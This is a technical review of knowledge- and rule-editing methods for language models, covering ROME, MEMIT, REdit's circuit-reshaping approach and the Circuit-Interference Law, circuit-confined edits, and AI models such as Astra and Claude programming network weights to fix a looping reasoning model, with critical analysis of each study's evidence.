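The edit in the worked example also failed on locality. After it, GPT-J continued "The arithmetic mean of two numbers a and b is calculated by the formula:" with "The geometric mean of a and b is". The two names share a word and have similar meanings, so their keys are presumably similar, and the formula for ROME's side effects predicts this kind of spillover. The edit did not damage GPT-J's answer for the area of a circle, which has a less similar name.

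Attaching an edit to a rule's name also limits where the new rule can apply. A square with the same area as a 16 by 9 rectangle has sides of length 12, which is the geometric mean of 16 and 9. A model could answer a question about that square without using the words "geometric mean", so an edit attached to the name would probably not change the answer. That is desirable here, since the side's length doesn't depend on what people call it. But it suggests that these edits mostly change what a term refers to.

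Redefining a term can still change a rule, but rules with names are a convenient case for fact editors. A person can pose the sum 2+3\*3 without writing "order of operations", and people almost never name a grammar rule when they apply it.

### From a law to its cases

Legal and medical rules often give the same result for every case they cover, which should make them easier for a fact editor to handle. In the drink-driving example from Zhou and colleagues, every driver in the range gets the same penalty. The model has to recognise that a reading falls within the range, but it can then give the answer the edit supplied.

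The benchmark edits a general rule and then tests the cases that follow from it, on average about ten per rule in the mixed set. The scores measure how many words or word parts the model's answer shares with the right one. After three edits to LLaMA-2-7B, ROME scored 95.3 on the cases in the mixed set. In separate tests on each domain, it scored 72.6 for history, 54.8 for medicine and 5.9 for law. Three rules are a tiny sample, but this is some evidence that editing a rule with a fact editor can also change the model's answers on the rule's cases. After 100 edits, however, ROME's score on the mixed set had fallen to 5.8, as damage from the repeated changes built up.

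Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the rules outside the model and leave its original weights unchanged. Their method, Rule-Transfer Editing, uses a second network to compress each rule into a set of vectors. For each question, it combines the vectors of the most relevant rules and places them ahead of the question in every attention layer, where the model can use them like extra prompt text. The method scored 44.3 on the cases after 100 edits and 39.3 after all the edits in the test set. GRACE scored 1.9 on the cases after all the edits, although it scored 85.8 on reproducing the rules themselves.

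Part of the advantage comes from advance training, which ROME doesn't have. Zhou and colleagues train the second network on thousands of other rules together with their cases, so it learns to apply a rule to its cases.

### Concepts and their consequences

Editing the definition of a concept raises a similar problem, since the new definition should change what the model believes about everything the concept covers. An earlier benchmark, ConceptEdit, tests this in a limited way. According to Zhou and colleagues, it checks whether an edit changes which examples the model counts as belonging to a concept, such as whether the company FrancoAngeli is a publisher. In *RelEdit*, Niu, Peng and colleagues added questions that require reasoning about relations between concepts. They found that models edited with existing methods have trouble reasoning about concepts related to the edited one.

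One response is to edit the consequences too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) extracts logical rules from databases of facts and uses them, together with the model's own reasoning, to work out which other facts must change. It then updates those facts as a chain. DMLE's results suggest that this should help, because most of its gain on rule understanding came from supplying forms that MEMIT had left the model to infer. The approach suits edits whose consequences can be listed, but a rule of arithmetic has infinitely many.

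### Facts inside procedures

When people ask a model how to do something, a single outdated fact can spoil the instructions. In an example from *SCEDIT* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese citizen asks how to travel from Beijing to Singapore. If the model lacks information about Singapore's visa exemption, its instructions include an unnecessary visa application.

Fact editors sometimes change more than the answer to a direct question. After Meng and colleagues used ROME to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model wrote that Curie had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. ScEdit measures how far such edits carry over to how-to instructions. In one example, the edit changes the maker of the Panamera from Porsche to Ford, and the test question is how to book a maintenance service for the car.

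Li and colleagues scored the edits automatically. They had GPT-4 write instructions that mention the old fact, then cut each one off just before the first mention. An edit counts as successful if the model assigns a higher probability to the new fact than to the old one as the continuation. They produced 7,342 such prompts for 1,830 false facts. The editors they tested scored on average 27% lower on these prompts than on ordinary paraphrases.

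The results for Llama 3, in percent, show how much the editors differ:

| Method | Direct question | Instructions | Neighbouring facts in instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.32 | 9.19 | 92.53 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.00 | 98.82 | 8.37 |
| ROME | 99.95 | 90.24 | 75.71 |
| MEMIT | 98.63 | 58.86 | 92.13 |
| New fact in the prompt | 92.30 | 77.02 | 56.48 |

ROME and MEMIT look almost equally good when the model is asked about the edited fact directly. In instructions, a model edited with MEMIT often reverts to the old fact, but the edit barely changes neighbouring facts. A model edited with ROME uses the new fact more widely, but the edit does more damage to neighbouring facts. Fine-tuning makes the model give the new answer almost everywhere, including where it's wrong.

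The test is somewhat harder than it needs to be, because GPT-4 wrote the opening steps as if the old fact were true, and a model could sensibly continue that way. Li and colleagues also had the models write complete instructions, which human and automatic judges rated. Even editors that did well on the first test had considerable room for improvement on the second.

These edits change a fact that a procedure uses without changing the procedure, much as making a singular subject plural doesn't change the agreement rule. Booking a service takes the same steps for a Ford as for a Porsche, apart from whom to call. The visa exemption goes a little further because it removes a step, but the model still has to work out that the step is no longer needed. None of the editors in the study stores an order of steps directly.

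## Can a rule of logical inference be edited?

Rules of logic offer a fact editor even fewer cues than formulas do, because people use these rules without naming them, and two problems that need the same rule may share hardly any words. Lei and colleagues, whose definitions of generality and locality appeared earlier, tried to edit such rules, a task they call reasoning editing.

Each edit targets one reasoning pattern, or template. One example is transitivity, the rule that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. If a model gets this wrong on a medical question and an editor corrects it, the correction should carry over to mathematics. It should also leave other patterns unchanged, such as modus tollens, the rule that if A implies B and B is false, then A is false.

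| Problem | Right answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| If the artery is blocked, the muscle gets no oxygen. If the muscle gets no oxygen, it dies. The artery is blocked. Does the muscle die? | True | Edit success |
| If a number is divisible by 12, it is divisible by 6. If it is divisible by 6, it is divisible by 3. This number is divisible by 12. Is it divisible by 3? | True | Generality |
| If a number is divisible by 6, it is even. This number is not even. Is it divisible by 6? | False | Locality (modus tollens) |
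| The second problem again, but this number is *not* divisible by 12. Is it divisible by 3? | N/A | Locality |

The last answer is "N/A" because the number could be 9 or 10. A model that had only learned to say "true" after two chained implications would get it wrong.

The test problems come from ContextHub, a benchmark that turns logical templates into questions about 11 subject areas, plus an abstract version with meaningless strings of letters. Each template yields 60 problems. The published counts imply 6 templates at the easiest level, 10 at level 2 and 48 at level 3.

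### Finding the circuit behind a pattern

Lei and colleagues suspected that editing one pattern affects others because the patterns share circuits. To test this, they needed to find the circuit for each pattern. One way is to go through the connections between the model's components, called edges, and replace the activation each one carries with the activation from a different run, one edge at a time. The most important edges are those whose replacement changes the answer most. But each edge needs its own run, which is too slow for a model with many edges.

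Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced a shortcut called edge attribution patching. It estimates the effect of every edge from two runs of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to get gradients. If $s$ is the log-probability of the right answer and $v_e$ is the activation on edge $e$, the estimate is

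$$\text{EAP}(e) = \nabla_{v_e} s\cdot\big(v_e^{\text{corrupted}} - v_e^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

The bracketed term measures how far the replacement would move the activation, and the gradient measures how strongly the right answer's score responds to such a move. Lei and colleagues average the result over ten problems with the same pattern and keep the 5% of edges that matter most to the right answer.

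The estimates are crude. When Syed and colleagues compared them with real replacements on one task, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation and were about twice as large as they should have been. Even so, the method was better overall than a slower automated method at recovering circuits that researchers had already mapped by hand.

The choice of corrupted problem is another difficulty. It keeps the premises but asks about the first item in them, which should turn a reasoning question into a check of a stated fact but doesn't always. In the earlier example, the premises are that uplift or erosion would produce steep mountains and that there are none, and the question is about erosion. The corrupted version would ask about uplift, which requires the same inference and has the same answer. If the method were applied literally, the comparison would cancel out much of the reasoning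 it was meant to reveal.

### Overlap and interference

Let $w_i(e)$ be the importance of edge $e$ to pattern $i$. One measure of the distance between two circuits is

$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \min\big(w_i(e),\,w_j(e)\big)}{\sum_e \max\big(w_i(e),\,w_j(e)\big)}$$

where the sums cover every edge in either circuit. Identical circuits have a distance of 0, and circuits with no edges in common have a distance of 1. If two edges have weights 3 and 1 for one pattern and 1 and 1 for the other, the distance is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

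Lei and colleagues use two further measures. One replaces the formula with $\sum_e |w_i(e)-w_j(e)|$ divided by the same denominator, which gives the same result because the absolute difference between two numbers is the larger minus the smaller. The other, optimal transport distance, is the least shifting needed to move one circuit's weight onto the other's, counting both how much weight moves and how far, so edges in similar places count as partly alike.

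The researchers then edited the model on one pattern $i$ and measured how far its accuracy on each other pattern $j$ moved:

$$\Delta_{i\to j} = \big|\text{Acc}_j(\text{after}) - \text{Acc}_j(\text{before})\big|$$

Patterns interfered with each other more when their circuits were closer. The correlation had the same sign for every distance measure and held up when the researchers varied the edit size, random seed and problem sample. They call this the Circuit-Interference Law and describe interference as proportional to circuit overlap.

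"Law" is too strong a word, because a negative correlation and a downward-sloping line show only a tendency. Proportionality would also require circuits with no overlap to cause no interference. The measure also ignores direction, so repairing a related pattern counts as interference just as much as damaging it. At level 1, only six patterns make up the 30 ordered pairs, and each pattern appears in ten of them, so the pairs are far from independent.

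A shared answer might also cause both the overlap and the interference. Edge attribution measures effects on the right answer's score, so two patterns whose answer is "false" may seem to share a circuit partly because both lead to the same word. They would also respond alike to an edit that made the model say "false" more often. Similarity of meaning could have a comparable effect. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) found a gap of 18.5 percentage points between learning a concept alongside the least related concepts and learning it alongside the most related ones. Relatedness alone, with no shared words, accounted for about 60% of that gap.

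The correlation could still be useful, because an editor could measure circuit distances beforehand to see which other patterns to check. But the calculation about learning rates showed that, to first order, an edit's effect on another problem depends on the product of the two problems' gradients, which is a simpler predictor. It would be good to know whether circuit distance predicts anything that this product doesn't.

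### How REdit works

Changing the overlap between circuits and seeing whether interference changes too would be better evidence than a correlation. Lei and colleagues' method, REdit, does roughly this by first training the model to separate the circuits of different patterns, then making an ordinary edit.

1. **Reshape the circuits.** The importance scores of all the edges form a vector, which REdit scales to length 1. For each pattern, it takes the vector $\tilde w$ from one group of problems, a second vector $\tilde w_+$ from other problems with the same pattern, and vectors $\tilde w_j$ from different patterns. Training lowers the loss

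$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{\tilde w\cdot\tilde w_+}}{e^{\tilde w\cdot\tilde w_+}+\sum_j e^{\tilde w\cdot\tilde w_j}}$$

   which falls when circuits for the same pattern become more alike and circuits for different patterns less alike.

2. **Make the change carry over to new patterns.** Each round starts from the current weights $\theta$ and trains separate copies on different sets of patterns, for five steps each. The model then moves part of the way towards the average of the copies, $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(\bar\phi-\theta)$, where $\bar\phi$ is that average. Changes that help only one set should partly cancel out. This technique is a form of meta-learning.

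3. **Protect existing behaviour.** A penalty keeps the model's predictions close to what they were on problems it already answers correctly. A second protection works on each proposed update $u$. If $g$ is the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss, REdit removes half of the part of $u$ that lies along $g$:

$$u' = u - \tfrac12\,\frac{u\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g$$

   Removing all of it would leave the prediction loss unchanged to first order.

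4. **Edit.** Ten steps of LoRA training on a single problem teach the model the right answer.

Reshaping takes a little over three hours on four A100 chips, in 200 rounds of about a minute each. The same reshaped model can then be used for many edits.

Two details of the published method can't be right as written. The pseudocode defines $g$ as the gradient of the whole reshaping objective, which makes it the same vector as $u$, so the second protection would only halve every step. The paper also gives $\eta$ as one millionth, and at that value all 200 rounds together would move the model about 1/5,000 as far as one copy moves in one round. The results suggest that the actual program differed from this description, and the released code should show what it did in both places.

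### Results on logic problems

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters. The scores are percentages, with generality first and locality second:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 60.7 / – | 53.2 / – | 45.1 / – |
| LoRA | 63.8 / 84.9 | 58.4 / 91.5 | 50.1 / 92.3 |
| ROME | 67.8 / 89.8 | 61.3 / 93.1 | 51.5 / 94.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 67.9 / 87.0 | 58.8 / 93.3 | 54.2 / 92.2 |
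| REdit | 74.1 / 94.3 | 64.8 / 94.3 | 55.0 / 94.4 |

Locality here must mean the share of previously correct answers that stayed correct after the edit, because a model that is right 60.7% of the time could hardly score 94.3% on all the other problems.

At level 1, REdit gains 13.4 points of generality over the unedited model, while LoRA without reshaping gains 3.1. REdit also does less damage to the model's other behavior. Its advantage shrinks on harder problems. At level 3, REdit leads AlphaEdit by 0.8 points, less than the reported spread of REdit's score (1.6), and ROME has slightly better locality.

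Brain-inspired modular training, another method in the comparison, also encourages a network to form separate modules before the edit. Its generality at level 1 was 72.2%, nearly the same as REdit's, but its locality was only 61.5%, so separating a model's parts is evidently not enough if doing so damages what the model already does well.

The scores are modest in absolute terms. At level 3, a model that has just learned the answer to one problem gets other problems with the same pattern right only 55% of the time. Repeating the trained answer for every problem with that pattern would score 100%, and guessing among three equally common answers would score 33%.

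Some of the gains may come from something other than learning the pattern. ROME often failed on the problem it was editing, yet it raised accuracy on other problems with the same pattern by 7.1 points at level 1. These edits probably changed something broader, such as how readily the model answers "N/A".

### How much does reshaping contribute?

The ablations remove the meta-learning or one of the two protections. At level 1, each removal lowers generality by about 1 point and locality by 4 or 5 points. At level 3, the protections matter more for generality. Removing one or the other lowers it to 50.9% or 51.8%, barely above LoRA's 50.1%.

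None of these versions removes only the loss that separates circuits. A good control would shuffle which problems belong to which pattern, then reshape the model in the same way. If generality and locality still improved, separating the circuits would not be the reason. Lei and colleagues show that reshaping better separated both circuit distances and interference, with more carry-over within a pattern and less between patterns. This fits their account, but the same training could have caused both changes independently.

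The reshaping step also uses information that the other editors don't use. Its importance scores depend on the right answers to many problems, while a LoRA edit uses the answer to only one. The reshaped model is also somewhat more accurate even before editing, especially at level 1. Part of the 13.4-point gain therefore comes from reshaping alone, and the fairer baseline for generality is the reshaped model without an edit. Similarly, if the researchers measured locality by comparing answers with those of the reshaped model, the score would miss any damage from reshaping.

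Lei and colleagues best address these worries with a test in which they reshaped the model with 20–80% of the patterns and made their edits on the rest. Generality and locality fell slightly as the share used for reshaping shrank, but stayed higher than in a model with no reshaping. Reshaping therefore did more than teach the model the answers to the test patterns, though it could still have improved the model's logic in general.

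They also tested REdit on 600 problems from TemplateGSM, a set of school mathematics questions built from templates. In one template, someone sells some items in April and more in May, and the task is to find the total. This is a harder test of a rule because the answer changes with the numbers. Every method did worse than it had on logic. REdit still scored best on both measures, while ROME and AlphaEdit improved generality only a little.

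The ranking was similar on questions about dates, where REdit raised accuracy from 41.5% to 57.6%, compared with 50.8% for AlphaEdit and 44.2% for LoRA. On a second model, Gemma-3-1B, REdit beat AlphaEdit in generality at level 1 by only 1.4 points. Both models are very small by current standards, and larger ones may already handle these patterns so well that little needs repair.

### Does the overlap finding hold elsewhere?

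The closest thing to a replication is a study of ordinary fine-tuning, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026). Li, Sen and colleagues trained four models on one task, such as judging the sentiment of reviews, and tested them on a different kind of task, such as translation. They report that performance on the second task fell more when the two tasks shared more of their 400 most important edges.

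The printed figures don't support this for every model. For Llama-2-7B, if all the listed changes are losses, the correlation is about −0.3, the opposite of the claim. Training that model on the question-answering set SQuAD cut its performance on the translation set Tatoeba by 87.8%, although the circuits overlapped by only 3.5%. Training it on Yelp reviews cut its performance on SQuAD by only 0.6%, with an overlap of 44.5%.

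The same researchers also froze the components that two tasks shared and trained only the rest. In all nine combinations they tried, across two models, this improved performance on the second task by 2% to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. An intervention like this is better evidence than a correlation, but freezing any part of a model limits how much training can change it, and the study doesn't compare the result with freezing equally many unshared components.

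Interference between skills may depend on overlap in the components a model uses, rather than in the weights an edit changes. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) examined models trained by reinforcement learning in several domains. Training in different domains changed mostly different neurons, but the domains still relied on many of the same neurons when the model ran. Mathematics and question answering had the highest overlap in active neurons, at 0.515, and performance on mathematics fell most after later training on question answering.

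The most serious challenge is that these circuits may not represent specific tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models and switched them off. When the circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLPs, as REdit's are, switching off a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. Even the circuits for unrelated tasks, such as addition and general science questions, shared most of their components. The gap was 29.4 points for circuits made of individual neurons, but few of those neurons recurred across examples of the same task.

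That is consistent with the correlation, since damage to either of two nearly identical circuits should affect both tasks. But the components they share may be general-purpose rather than specific to a rule. Some could serve logic in general. *A Implies B* (2024) describes attention heads that find the relevant premise, which almost any logic problem requires. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports mechanisms that work across categories of rule.

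Circuit distances are also noisy. When Li and Subramani used two methods to find circuits for the same task, the circuits overlapped by only 0.23, while circuits that a single method found for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), which used the same 5% cut-off as Lei and colleagues, circuits for variants of one task shared on average between 0.30 and 0.66 of their edges. Such noise would normally weaken a correlation, so the true link between overlap and interference could be stronger than the measured one. But it also makes the distance between any two particular patterns a poor guide to how much they interfere.

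Low overlap does not guarantee that two circuits are independent, either. In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) studied tasks such as moving one or two places forward or back through the weekdays, months or alphabet. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuits for these tasks shared few neurons, with a median overlap of 0.12. They switched off one task's neurons while the model did another task, then filled them with activations from the first task. This restored more of the lost performance when both tasks moved by the same amount than when they moved by different amounts, a difference equal to 65% of the loss. The experiment involved no edit, but it suggests that circuits with few neurons in common can do interchangeable work.

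### Confining an edit to a circuit

REdit reshapes circuits but makes the edit with ordinary LoRA. Other methods don't reshape circuits and restrict the edit to a single circuit.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* to make edited facts carry over into multi-step reasoning. For example, if an edit changes Fernando Santos's citizenship, the model should also change its answer when asked for the head of state of his country. Their method, MCircKE, runs a refined form of edge attribution on a question that chains the facts together, keeps the top few thousand edges, and trains LoRA additions only on the components those edges connect.

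In GPT-2 Large, the model edited with MCircKE answered 50.4% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 24.1% for unrestricted LoRA and 15.0% for ROME. The next best method, from *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), scored 35.0%. It trains on generated multi-step questions instead of choosing a circuit. MCircKE's lead was much smaller in GPT-J, at 59.3% to 56.3%. MCircKE also changes a fact rather than the inference, and it needs the chain of facts that the edit should affect in advance, because it uses that chain to find the circuit.

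Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, tried to repair the reasoning itself. Their method compares a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem and finds the word where the model goes wrong. In one problem, the model worked out that there were 29 boys and that 6 girls were absent, but then went wrong by continuing "but no" instead of "but the". The method then looks for attention heads and neurons that favour the right word when their outputs are doubled, and trains only those.

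The study also includes a version that finds the decisive word in the same way but can change any component. These are the percentages of test problems each model solved:

| Model | Before | Circuit only | Any component | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |

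Restricting the change to the circuit made almost no difference, and both versions had only small effects on tests of general knowledge. Finding the right word mattered more, as a simpler version that used the first word where the two solutions differed did worse on every model. Prakash and colleagues' own comparison suggests that most of the improvement came from well-chosen training examples, although they present the results as evidence for targeting circuits.

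A circuit can also limit which parameters a behavioural edit changes. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) trains one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and another to comply, changing less than 5% of the parameters in each. It then scales the difference between the two copies' weights and adds it to the original weights, choosing the scale so that the model doesn't refuse too many harmless requests.

If whole attention heads and MLPs serve too many tasks, an editor may need smaller units. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits weight matrices into finer components and deletes those that most affect a chosen feature of the activations. With two of the splitting methods, these deletions affected the chosen feature more selectively than random deletions did. With a third, they were usually no more selective than random deletions. Removing a feature is still a much simpler change than correcting an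 inference, which requires the model to use the same premises in a new way.

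## Can an edit be written by reading the weights?

In the edits described so far, people worked out how to change a model, and a formula or a training run then produced the new weights. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues gave that work to another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They showed Astra the weights of various networks and asked it what a network does, how to repair it, or what weights a new one should have. Astra could not use gradients or write a training loop. The researchers call this approach weight-space programming.

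Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, points out that the term covers both understanding a network from a printed list of its weights and using code to analyse and change a network. The best-known result, Astra's repair of a small language model, is an example of the second. The repair also depended on running the model, not only on reading its weights.

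### How Astra stopped a model repeating itself

Qwen3.5-0.8B is a small language model that reasons at length before it answers. Its developers warn that it tends to get stuck repeating the same few lines of reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit.

Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make this model better at mathematics. Astra had a Python session with the weights loaded and a budget of 50 forward passes, each of which ran the model on a batch of practice problems or texts. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the steps:

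1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. Each pair had a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of the same reasoning.
2. It ran the model on all eight and recorded the residual stream at one layer. The average over the looping texts minus the average over the productive ones, scaled to length 1, gave a "loop direction" $u$.
3. It edited $W$, the second matrix of the MLP, in layers 15 and 19. Each column $w_j$ of $W$ is what one neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. Astra subtracted a multiple of the part that points along $u$:

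$$w_j \to w_j - \alpha\,(u^\top w_j)\,u$$

4. It tried different strengths $\alpha$ and different sets of columns, and tested each edit on fresh practice problems.

With $\alpha = 1$, a column no longer writes anything along the loop direction $u$. Astra finally chose $\alpha = 6$, so a column that used to write 0.1 along $u$ now writes 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. It pushes the model away from looping five times as hard as it once pushed towards looping.

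| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33 |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48 |
| A random direction | 12.5 |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55 |

The 64 edited columns were those that wrote most along $u$ in looping text. Each has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. Finding $u$ took 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and the strength took about 8 hours.

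After the edit, only 33% of the answers on MATH-500 hit the token limit, and accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 13.8% to 67.1%. The edit also carried over to IFEval, a test of following instructions, raising the score from 21.0% to 62.3%.

Astra then failed to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Gemma's mathematics score started at 6.8% and never got above 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues concluded that an edit like this can only uncover an ability the model already has.

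### A car that had to back up first

Another of their experiments looks more like a change of rule. A network with 171,664 weights controlled a simulated car that had to back up before it could jump over an obstacle. The trained network always drove straight at the obstacle and failed in all 256 attempts. Astra had only the weights and no tools, and it changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply. The car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

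In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) counts this and the Qwen repair among the well-measured results, because both rest on many trials and the researchers released complete logs. Maier is less impressed by the evidence that Astra can identify what a network was trained to do, which consists of four correct answers about games and three about shapes. There was also only one search at each budget, and larger budgets did not always give better results. With 25 forward passes instead of 50, Qwen reached only 14.1% on MATH-500 and scored lower on IFEval than with 10.

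In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated all eight experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 as the editor, mostly on new networks. Claude was less successful at reading weights than at repairing networks. It named three of four Atari games from the weights of networks trained to play them, getting 14 of 20 attempts right. But when asked to name the training language of three small text models, it answered "English" all 15 times, although one had learned from Python code and another from Japanese in Roman letters.

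Claude repaired two failing controllers. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. A lunar lander that had only hovered succeeded in 85.6% of episodes after the edit. Kundu found that both edited networks implement known textbook controllers. A standard one for MountainCar pushes the car in whichever direction it is already moving.

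So in these cases the editor knew a better rule and wrote it into the weights. This did change the rule, but these networks have fewer than 5,000 weights and do only one task. An editor can overwrite most of the weights without damaging anything else, which isn't possible in a language model.

### Sixteen searches

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, tested Astra more widely as an editor of language models. They ran 16 searches on Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each with 50 requests to run the model. Astra never saw the test questions, and it could keep the original weights. The table shows 14 of the searches, with scores in percent and changes in percentage points. An asterisk marks an edit that Astra tried and rejected.

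| Test | 0.8B before | Change | 9B before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.35 | +29.45 | 97.70 | −0.35\* |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 25.25 | +4.42 | 80.05 | +1.01\* |
| Medicine (MedXpertQA) | 10.57 | +0.24\* | 34.57 | −1.11\* |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 34.17 | +0.90\* | 82.89 | −0.74\* |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 21.40 | +36.72 | 89.30 | +1.85 |
| Scientific problems (SciBench) | 1.38 | +17.11 | 72.46 | +3.03 |
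| Scientific code (SciCode) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.54 | +1.54 |

Astra kept the original weights in six searches. The test scores suggest this was the right choice, since none of the rejected edits would have raised the score by more than about a point. Practice scores were a poor guide to test scores. For example, the 9B mathematics edit gained 29.69 points on practice questions but lost 0.35 on the test. Of the three edits that Astra kept for the 9B model, the best gained 3 points, and the gain on SciCode was one more solved problem out of 65.

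The other two searches repeated the 0.8B mathematics experiment and gained 5.00 and 27.30 points, compared with 29.45 the first time. All three edits changed the same matrix, but the first changed 1,023 values and the others changed between one and two million. The search that gained 5 points had begun with instructions to focus on loops, so its smaller gain may not be due to chance alone.

### One column of one matrix

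The edit with 1,023 changed values modifies the second MLP matrix $W$ in layer 23, the model's last layer. Astra averaged the output vectors of five words that express doubt ("Wait", "However", "But", "Maybe" and "Perhaps") and subtracted the average output vector of eight words that move an argument forward, such as "Therefore" and "Next". It then adjusted the result for the model's final scaling step and set its length to 1. The resulting vector $u$ points from the second group of words towards the first.

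Astra then subtracted $u$ from column 507 of $W$. If $a$ is the vector of neuron activations that $W$ multiplies, and $e_{507}$ is the vector with a 1 in position 507 and zeros elsewhere, the edit is

$$W' = W - \alpha\,u\,e_{507}^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W'a = Wa - \alpha\,a_{507}\,u$$

with $\alpha = 1$. The MLP's output is the same as before except for the last term. When neuron 507 has an activation of 2, the layer subtracts $2u$ from the residual stream, and when the neuron is silent, nothing changes. No further layer processes the result, so the subtraction acts almost directly on the model's choice of the next word. It makes "Wait" less likely and "Therefore" more likely.

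Astra ran several controls on 48 practice problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens:

| Version | Correct out of 48 |
|---|---|
| Original | 6 |
| Edited, $\alpha = 1$ | 20 |
| Neuron 507 switched off | 4 |
| $u$ reversed, half strength | 0 |
| Random direction of the same length | 10 |

The direction clearly matters, but switching neuron 507 off did not help, so the neuron was not causing the loops. Astra used it to add an effect that the original model lacked, rather than to repair a faulty part. If the neuron is active at most tokens, the edit is close to discouraging the word "Wait" everywhere.

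The gain held up on 1,152 further practice questions, where correct answers rose from 126 to 484 and only 19 went from right to wrong. The model solved none of 64 harder competition problems before or after the edit.

### How much of this needs a frontier model?

Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have repaired Qwen the same way. The repair used a familiar method from work on steering, which is to compare looping with normal text, take the difference and trim the weights responsible. Goedecke compares this to patching a compiled program, which is possible, but people normally change the source code and recompile it, and the equivalent for a model is training.

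Barry went further and replaced most of Astra's search with a standard calculation. Astra's change to each matrix has the form $uv^\top$, where $v$ has one number per neuron. At token $t$, with activations $h_t$, it adds $(v\cdot h_t)\,u$ to the residual stream. A good $v$ should push looping tokens away from $u$ and leave productive ones alone, while changing as little as possible. That is a linear program:

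$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot h_t \le -\delta \ \text{ for } t\in R, \qquad |v\cdot h_t|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for } t\in P$$

Here $R$ is a set of looping tokens and $P$ is a set of productive ones. No $v$ meets every condition, so the program allows violations but penalizes them. Barry limited the program to eight neurons per layer. Each solution took about a minute.

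| Edit | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 14.1 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 50.9 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7 | 69.6 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, automatic direction | 16,271 | 47.8 | 65.4 | 60.4 |

For the last row, a simple repetition detector labelled the model's own text, so no language model took part in designing the edit.

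Even the linear program proved unnecessary for this task. Barry found that a steering vector, which gives every token the same push, has the same effect. In *Just sort it! A note on the LP behind rank-one anti-loop edits*, Fischetti (2026) picked the eight neurons with the steadiest activations and divided the push equally among them. Over 1,000 problems this scored 67.0%, compared with 67.4% for the linear program and 9.5% for the unedited model. A neuron with steady activation adds nearly the same vector at every token, so Fischetti concludes that the edit works as an almost constant push along $u$.

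Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, reached a similar conclusion from ordinary training. (This is not the Syed who introduced edge attribution patching.) Training 140 well-chosen weights raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4% to 39.0% with a 4,096-token limit. The training favoured the steadiest channels in the first three layers. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those channels.

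Syed also found that the strength of Astra's own edit varies with the text. The edited neurons write 40–56% more along $u$ in looping text than in text that finishes, so the push is stronger where it is needed. The results from Barry and Fischetti suggest that most of the gain doesn't depend on this variation.

An even simpler fix is to switch off thinking mode, which gave the unedited model a score of 41.0% on MATH-500 in Syed's tests. Astra's edit scored 52.1% under its own, more generous token limit, and a combination of Astra's edit and one of Syed's at half strength reached 62.2%. So the long reasoning helps once the model can finish it, but much of the gain from 7.9% came from leaving a setting in which the model barely works.

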